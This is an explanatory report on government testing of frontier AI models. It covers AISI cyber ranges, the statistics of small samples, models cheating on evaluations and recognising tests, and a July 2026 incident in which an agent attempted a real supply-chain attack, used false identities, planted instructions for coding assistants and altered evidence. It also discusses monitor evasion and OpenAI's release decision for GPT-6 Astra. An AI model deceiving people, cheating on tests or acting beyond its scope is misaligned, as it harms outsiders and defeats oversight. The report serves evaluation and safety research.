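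AISI also estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from less than threefold a year to nearly sixfold.

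Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could no longer measure by how much. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Without the limit on tokens, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks, with only a few timings for the longest ones, and used experts' estimates for the rest.

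The institute needed a harder test, so it spent five months building "Zero Energy", the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The designers of earlier ranges had put in a route for the model to find. The security company SpecterOps helped build the range, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. They started without login credentials and received no hints.

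GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. It was slower and more expensive, at 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had raised its forecasts of cyber progress throughout the year but still found them too low, the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare reported in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

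AISI attached several caveats to the result. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public could not do. The network had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. It was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations now use. AISI had also turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers had intended, so they began from what AISI called "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The next version of the simulation will have one starting point outside the network and another inside.

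The error makes the test poor evidence about breaking in from outside. It matters much less for what the models did once inside, where they formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or avoid a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his colleagues commonly see.

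### What ten attempts can show

Ten or twelve attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes in ten suggest a rate of 30%, but a model with a true rate of 15% or 50% could easily produce the same result. A 95% confidence interval contains the rates that fit the result reasonably well. For three in ten, it runs from about 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, to about 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. If all twelve attempts succeed, the lower end is the success rate *p* at which the chance of twelve successes in a row, *p*¹², is 2.5%, which is about 74%.

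| Range | Model | Complete successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

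The improvement between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview is therefore less certain than it looks. If they were equally good, chance alone would divide nine successes in twenty attempts at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint's success on "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, is better evidence that it had improved.

The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on "Zero Energy" is much clearer. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, the probability that all three failures would be its own by chance would be 1 in 455.

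Showing that a safeguard rarely fails usually takes many more attempts. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, a tester has a 37% chance of seeing no failures in 100 attempts. The tester needs about 300 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%, and about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. This is feasible with short prompts that software can send and mark. But on a range like "Zero Energy", 300 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost would cost about $50,000 and take more than six months of running time, although many of the runs could take place at once.

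These figures are also limited to the tasks and jailbreaks tested. Ten attempts on "The Last Ones" help to show how reliably the model can attack that network, but a hundred more would reveal little about how it would do on a different one. Similarly, 300 failed attempts with known jailbreaks give no assurance that the model would resist a new one.

### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

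A test gives a lower bound on a model's capability. A model that completes an attack can do so under the test's conditions, but one that fails may have been limited by the testers' methods. On "The Last Ones", for example, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with more. AISI also treats the "Zero Energy" results as a minimum. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them.

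GPT-6 Astra's results show how much a finding can depend on the test. Irregular, a private company that evaluates AI models for security risks, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* in September 2026 that the model had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, AISI reported that the same model had taken over a hardened network in every run it finished. The two sets of targets were different, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so Irregular may have been right about its own targets, but its result was not a limit on the model's ability.

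Testers can reduce this problem by giving the model advantages that a capable attacker would have. In 122 runs with seven models in July 2026, AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access. Internet access brought its own dangers, and AISI ran "Zero Energy" without it.

A test result can be a lower bound on what a model can do in a simulation and still overstate the damage it could do outside. "The Last Ones" had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms, so a real network could be considerably harder to attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in cyber tests for this reason. Irregular did measure evasion, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting weaknesses, but it scored 52% on evasion,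 compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Getting better at attacking networks may therefore have done little to help it hide from defenders.

### Models that cheat

A model may also reach the right answer by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

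*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's study attempted to cheat. AISI examined 475 runs of each model. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With this many runs, the 95% interval is about three percentage points either side of the highest rate and slightly less for the lowest, so those two models probably differ, but the figures do not support a ranking of neighbouring models. AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating, and thought that how a company trains a model has a substantial effect.

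These rates are lower bounds, because AISI used another language model to look for cheating in the records of the runs, and it may have missed some cases. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they did not always acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that the models wrote while working often did not mention the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this part of the study.

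The most obvious effect of cheating is to make a model look more capable than it is. AISI staff therefore read the transcripts behind every capability result the institute publishes, and as far as they know, no successful cheating has affected those results. CAISI has also studied the problem, in Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

Cheating also weakens results that seem reassuring. If testers discard a run in which the model took a shortcut, they still do not know whether it could have succeeded without it. If they ask a model to find flaws in software and it reports none, it may not have done the work. Checking for cheating also takes time that testers may not have before a launch. AISI cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as a case in which cheating significantly affected the result.

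### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently when tested. It could sandbag in a test of dangerous abilities, and in a test of its behaviour it could follow rules that it would break elsewhere. Training may have caused this by rewarding good behaviour in situations that look like tests, so neither requires anything like human cunning.

AISI's study of cheating did not measure whether models recognize that they are being tested, but it gives some reason for concern. A model that looks for the answer in the testing software is already responding to features of the test unrelated to the task. Neither asking the model nor reading its reasoning reliably revealed the cheating, so a tester cannot rely on either method to rule out that a model recognized the test.

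More runs do not solve the problem. A model might break its instructions in 5% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 99% of tests, it would misbehave in only 0.05% of the institute's runs, or one in 2,000. An institute that carried out 300 runs would then have about an 86% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If it saw none, it could claim 95% confidence, by the standard calculation, that the failure rate was below 1%, even though the rate in real use was 5%.

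Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, so that a model recognises fewer of them as tests. They can also compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release, if the developer shares the records. Probes may also help if the developer allows white-box access.

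## Can government testing itself cause harm?

A government test can harm people outside it if the testers give a model real tools and remove the filters that normally restrain it. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, models in one of AISI's cyber tests targeted real people and organisations on the live internet. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the models from succeeding.

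### The incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes an exercise that compared an existing cyber range with a new one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges. It gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity partners, took 17 of these actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

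In the worst incident, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent had searched the internet for terms related to the exercise and found an open-source project with a matching name. It planned to corrupt a developer's software and wait for an automatic update to install the code on a machine in the test range, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The developers and their software had no connection with the test.

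The agent kept trying for 34 hours. It submitted the malicious code together with a genuine bug fix, wrote to the maintainers under false names, and hid instructions where their AI coding assistants might read and follow them. When Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned that the contribution contained malware, the agent denied it, altered the evidence and used a second account to vouch for the first. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own finding, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters report. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the contribution.

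Demir's precaution mattered because the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment, as shown in a diagram from AISI's technical report that the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. On an ordinary computer, the agent might have reached Demir's files and passwords.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. In one, according to OpenAI, the model used a public service to make a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for software on the range, but the setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

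AISI's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when data began leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had not built any live monitoring for this evaluation.

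The Hacker News cautioned that the totals of 17 and 2 are counts, not rates, which makes them a poor basis for comparing the models. Mythos 5 took its 17 actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took its 2 in one of 35 (3%). These rates are also hard to interpret, because the runs were not independent. One agent publicly offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and posted instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

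### Why testers connect a model to the internet

AISI had switched off the classifiers because testers learn little about a model's ability from a blocked request. It allowed internet access because a capable attacker would have it, and because a model without it might fail for lack of a tool that anyone can download.

But an agent that can download tools can usually also open accounts, send messages and upload files. A list of permitted websites only partly solves this, because GitHub, where Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, is also an obvious place to look for security tools.

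Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. AISI had anticipated this kind of criticism, noting that both choices were common practice in frontier evaluations. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, but conceded that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. AISI also had some warning, because its study of cheating, published four days before the first of these actions, had found models attacking systems that were not their target.

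The design of the exercise made the problem worse. In some runs AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so the task appeared to have no solution within the permitted scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend. The faulty instructions do not explain all of the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

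Testers can restrict a model's internet access without cutting it off entirely. They could keep copies of common tools inside the range, allow downloads but block uploads, or require a person to approve contact with each new site. All of these sacrifice some realism, and whether that matters depends partly on the result. The two models that took over "Zero Energy" did so without internet access, but if they had failed, AISI would have found it harder to tell whether they lacked the ability or the tools.

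### What AISI changed

On the day of the discovery, AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. It paused its highest-risk tests and promised three changes. It would put finer controls on network traffic in its cyber ranges and require staff to justify internet access each time, rather than allow it by default. It would monitor evaluations in real time and be able to block actions outside the scope. It would also design each test on the assumption that a capable model might exceed its instructions, and check that the task could be solved by the intended route.

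AISI also looked for earlier cases it might have missed. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

UK AISI had resumed most of its work by 1 October, when it published an update on the security changes it had made and those it still had to make. Three weeks later its researchers wrote that they were still expanding work on evaluation security, isolation and monitoring. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that the institute decided to run future evaluations without internet access, which goes further than its promise in August.

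### Why the agent called its targets simulated

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this explained the attack. AISI published the findings on 23 October.

On long tasks, an agent's software periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary. The researchers recreated the summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns, while a simulator produced the outside world's responses. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack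 would harm a real person and whether the attack was in scope.

Once there were about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still went ahead in three of 25. The instruction clearly helped, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

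A mistaken belief is therefore not enough to explain the attack. The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were also often bad. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence, even though many human programmers keep such files. It also reasoned circularly that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. All the invalid arguments the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably directed at completing the task.

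The investigation cannot establish what, if anything, the model believed during the original incident, because its written reasoning and its answers both come from the model and the researchers had no independent way to verify them. They suspect that training had rewarded convenient conclusions, but they lacked the information to check. Anthropic, which had that information, looked for a root cause after a similar incident of its own and could not find a single one. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic separately replayed the transcript of the AISI incident from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0–13% for three other models. This suggests that the particular model mattered a great deal, although the replays cover only one situation.

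The findings also complicate AISI's plan for real-time monitoring. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning may let an attack through if the reasoning confidently describes the target as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason. Monitoring the agent's actions avoids this problem. For example, traffic leaving the system triggered the July alert, regardless of what the model had written about it.

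### Testing on a simulated internet

AISI also built a test for this behaviour. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) published the first results on 28 September in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They used 100 scenarios that gave a model a difficult cyber challenge, a record of failed attempts and what looked like an accidental connection to the internet. Another language model simulated the outside world, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real person.

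A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope target in 29% of runs. The figure was 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. They designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so the rates do not show how often it would happen in an ordinary evaluation. More time might have raised the rates, because some runs ended while the model was still trying to create a false account.

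Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced attacks in early testing, GPT-6 Astra carried out a full attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in four of 49. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. An evaluator could easily remove that ambiguity by having the software refuse such requests.

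For the October investigation, Järviniemi and colleagues ran the test on eight models. They also examined the written reasoning in runs where a model stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Scope or harm |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
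| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Scope or harm |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Scope or harm |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Scope or harm |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Scope or harm |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for GPT-5.5 is less reassuring than the one for Opus 5.5, because a model that stops at an obstacle may go further once it can overcome it. But the newer Anthropic models may have low rates either because they improved or only because they recognised the test, since they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 did that the exercise was testing their behaviour.

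Simulation makes the test safe for outsiders but gives the model a reason to discount the consequences. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool responses were fabricated, so it might behave better on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend that evaluators treat attacks in simulation as important evidence, because models also describe real settings as simulated. Mythos 5 had done this in July, and Anthropic's models had done it in the company's own incidents. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google have also attacked real targets.

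### Who is answerable to an injured outsider?

AISI had the most control over the July test because it chose the task, opened the internet connection and decided how to monitor the agents. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* accordingly lists the institute as the "deployer". An injured person might also blame Anthropic, which had trained the model and let AISI disable the classifiers. Anthropic could answer that the institute had deliberately removed a protection and was responsible for replacing it.

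Since AISI found no resulting harm, nobody had an obvious reason to take the question to court. In Britain, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows people to sue the government for negligence much as they could sue a private employer. A claimant would have to show, among other things, that the harm was foreseeable. AISI would find this much harder to dispute now than in July, although it would have been difficult even then because OpenAI had disclosed a comparable incident on 21 July, the day AISI published its own study of cheating.

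Criminal law fits the case less well. The main offences in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 require a person to know that the access or act is unauthorised, and AISI's staff only found out afterwards what the agents had done.

Suing is even harder for an outsider in another country. Demir was in Texas, and American courts generally grant foreign governments immunity, with some exceptions. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed an American's case against Ethiopia over spyware on his computer because part of the alleged wrong had taken place abroad. Someone in Demir's position might therefore have to sue in Britain. If CAISI ran the test, the claimant could sue the American government for negligence, but the law exempts discretionary policy choices, and officials might argue that allowing internet access was such a choice.

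An institute and a developer could agree in advance which of them would pay if testing caused harm. The public British memoranda are not legally binding and the American texts are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any such agreement exists. An agreement would not remove an injured person's right to sue either of them.

An injured person first has to learn who was responsible. The agents used false identities, and the people they approached had no way to trace them to a British government laboratory. After the incident, AISI told GitHub, worked with it to notify the affected users and contacted other affected parties. It then investigated its own conduct in cooperation with Anthropic, whose model had caused most of the trouble. AISI has also arranged for METR to carry out an independent review, and in October it was giving METR the transcripts. A standing commitment to notify and compensate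 those affected, and to accept outside investigation, would leave less to AISI's discretion next time.

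## How do government tests relate to a company's own safety assessment?

A developer decides whether to release a model by comparing its own test results with limits it has set for itself. A government institute can add evidence or dispute the company's interpretation of the evidence, but under voluntary access the company makes the decision. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a well-documented example because the company explained its reasoning in stages over the preceding four weeks.

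### How a safety framework leads to a decision

OpenAI first published its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to do the research that produces better models. For each danger, OpenAI defines two levels, High and Critical. In biology, a High model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous one. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, when only the company is using it.

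These definitions are too general to test directly, so the company chooses tests and decides what score on each would be worrying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts this score at 31% for a set of 322 virology questions, roughly what an 80th-percentile human specialist scores. Astra scored above the worrying level on three of the four High-level biology tests, so OpenAI applied the High safeguards as a precaution.

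The Critical level leaves more to judgement, because it concerns work that few people have done. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests for this level and based their thresholds largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired two older tests. In one of them, some versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to infer how many correct answers to expect.

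A company with this much discretion could make its assessment stricter or more lenient. OpenAI was strict about refusals, for example, and counted them as correct in case the model knew the answer. On one set of 60 questions, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% threshold.

After the tests, OpenAI's staff write an internal report on the safeguards. The company's Safety Advisory Group reads it and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. The system card contains only a public summary of that report. It usually comes out with the model, so outsiders can't use it to challenge the decision before release.

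OpenAI can also change the rules. In April 2025, it revised the framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI began to strengthen its controls even though it had not established that Astra had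 reached this level.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework requires. OpenAI said it would work with selected AI safety organisations and "relevant government agencies" to test what the model could do, but it did not cite any government test result as a reason for slowing down.

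OpenAI had also become more cautious after an incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cyber evaluation. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) named the incident and the early evidence about Astra as the two developments that had made stronger safeguards urgent. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, and delayed a large training run for future versions until 28 August.

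On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, a rating it had given no earlier model. Part of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

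OpenAI also used results from Irregular, whose tests found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI gave Astra a higher rating than those results alone would have supported, and AISI's tests in December suggest that this caution was sensible.

But a Critical rating does not prevent a release. OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient, and on the same day as the rating, it announced that they were. It released Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning.

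The restrictions on the release mainly concerned cyber work. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's advanced cyber abilities. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. When OpenAI tested requests to build a demonstration attack that proves a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The restriction therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's ability to vet users and protect their accounts.

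OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can interrupt a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review a flagged action, while a task running through the company's programming interface simply stops. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitor could miss misbehaviour or react too late to prevent harm.

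### What AISI's test of Astra changed

AISI tested Astra before its release, and OpenAI included the findings in the system card. The findings covered the model's alignment and how easily a monitor could detect its misbehaviour. The section on cyber capability, which explains the Critical rating, contains no results from government tests. The sections on safeguards describe tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and by four private red-teaming organisations, but none by a government institute.

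AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematical problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning, and was much better at following instructions about what its written reasoning should look like. A monitor that relies on written reasoning might therefore miss something important. AISI concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether the model did so. It could not complete its monitoring tests of Astra as an agent and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

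Even if AISI received the model on the day of OpenAI's August announcement, it had at most 18 full working days before the release, fewer than the 20 in the EU's code of practice. AISI was also still improving the security of its own tests after its July incident, which may help explain why it published no cyber-range result for Astra until December.

AISI's alignment findings were harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote in its summary that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In one test, OpenAI gave the models very difficult cyber tasks and added a honeypot, a tempting target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the honeypot in 55% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulated supply-chain test, however, Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol.

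Both results may be right. OpenAI planted its targets close to the assigned task, while AISI's scenarios appeared to give the model access to the whole internet. A model could learn to leave a suspicious server alone and still try to deceive a stranger who maintains software. OpenAI cautioned that its result was limited evidence about other tasks. By designing a different test, AISI found a weakness that OpenAI's honeypot test had not revealed.

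OpenAI's system card described the attacks in AISI's simulation but did not compare their frequency with that of earlier models. UK AISI published that comparison in its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release, and it showed that Astra had done worse than its predecessor. The card also gave a lower figure for Astra, 12% (60 cases in 499 runs), compared with 29% in AISI's account. The two figures may count different things, since AISI's 29% included unsuccessful attempts to deliver malicious code. UK AISI says its purpose is to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are widely deployed. It did so in this case, but customers could already use Astra when the comparison became public.

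OpenAI did not attribute any change in the Critical rating, the release date or the access limits to AISI's test. It acknowledged the concern about monitoring but wrote that its own alignment evaluations made it confident in releasing the model. AISI had also found that the summaries of reasoning Astra provides to outside users were often missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks, so anyone relying on them to monitor the model would have had large gaps. OpenAI published this finding without saying whether it had fixed the fault.

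AISI may have had influence that this record does not show. The institute may have given private advice, and the Safety Advisory Group may have discussed its results before making a recommendation. The internal safeguards report might show whether this happened, but OpenAI withholds it because some details could help attackers. The record also contains nothing about testing by the American government. OpenAI had promised tests by government agencies in August, yet the main sections of the card name only AISI. CAISI may have tested Astra in a classified setting and reported only to officials.

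### How Anthropic has reported outside tests

Anthropic also publishes outside findings in its system cards. Its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described tests by AISI and Apollo Research in separate passages. As with Astra, the tests mainly examined the model's behaviour, and Anthropic decided whether to release it. In November 2025, UK AISI published its own account of alignment tests on three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

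The contrast with Astra is clearer in the timing of the cyber results. AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview within two weeks of Anthropic announcing the model in April 2026, so readers could soon compare Anthropic's claims with a government measurement. For Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical in cyber, readers waited three months for a comparable government result, although Irregular had published a cyber result of its own in September.

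A system card is a poor place to look for the full results of a government test because the developer decides how much space outside testers receive and can revise the document afterwards. OpenAI updated the Astra card several times in September. One revision added a warning that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not show the model would be reliable in other settings. If an institute publishes its own report soon enough to matter, readers can check the company's summary against it.

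### Weaknesses that companies repaired

The best public evidence that government testing can change a product is *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). It describes two joint projects with CAISI and AISI, one on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and the other on the security of its products. OpenAI says AISI sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes and others to changes in policies or classifiers.

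CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for a user, and found two weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. In September 2025, Anthropic gave a similar account of its work with the institutes. In one case, the testers' findings led it to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of weaknesses, not only the example they had found.

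These findings were easier to act on than AISI's results for Astra. A company can reproduce a specific fault in a filter, fix it and check that the attack no longer works. But if a model sometimes attacks outsiders in a simulation, the company may have to retrain it, and the new version may not behave better in other situations. The institutes also worked with the companies over several months, so they could report a weakness and test the repair without a launch date to meet.

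However, the companies chose which successes to describe, and OpenAI said that "some" reports led to fixes, so it is unclear what happened to the others. A fix also protects only against the attacks it covers. In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests, against the best-defended systems. Repeated testing is therefore more useful than a single test before launch.

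AISI has extended this work to the companies' internal systems. In July 2026 it reported early lessons from attacks on the monitors that frontier developers use on their own models. A weakness in these monitors could matter well before a model's release, since OpenAI was already using Astra internally in August.

### Government testers and private evaluators

AISI was one of many outside testers of Astra. Irregular tested Astra's cyber capabilities, SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, Apollo Research tested its tendency to deceive, and the security company Gray Swan tested its resistance to hidden instructions in documents and web pages. Four private organisations, which OpenAI did not name, tried to find jailbreaks.

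| | Government institute | Private evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | By agreement with the developer | By agreement or contract with the developer |
| Secrecy | Cleared staff can use classified knowledge and facilities | Usually limited to public knowledge and what the developer shares |
| Funding | Taxpayers | Fees, grants, donations or investors |
| Publication | Depends on the agreement and on officials | Depends on the agreement or contract |
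| Use of the findings | The developer and other parts of government | Mainly the developer |

Private evaluators can receive fairly deep access. OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version of Astra and two versions with safeguards. Unlike ordinary users, the four jailbreaking teams could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. They found no jailbreak that met the criteria OpenAI had set for a serious one. But OpenAI's own staff, who could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks. The company then added protections against them.

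Too little time can undermine good access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its reasoning for only two of them. In up to half of the samples, the model's output included a statement that it might be undergoing an evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence either way. This was a frank assessment to make in its client's or host's own document, and it made the result more useful to readers.

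A commercial evaluator that often reports bad news may worry about losing work, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation and praised the company's commitment to testing in the same article where it reported a sharp increase in dangerous capability. The praise does not show bias. METR has tried to avoid the problem by not taking payment from developers for evaluations, but it still needs them to provide the models.

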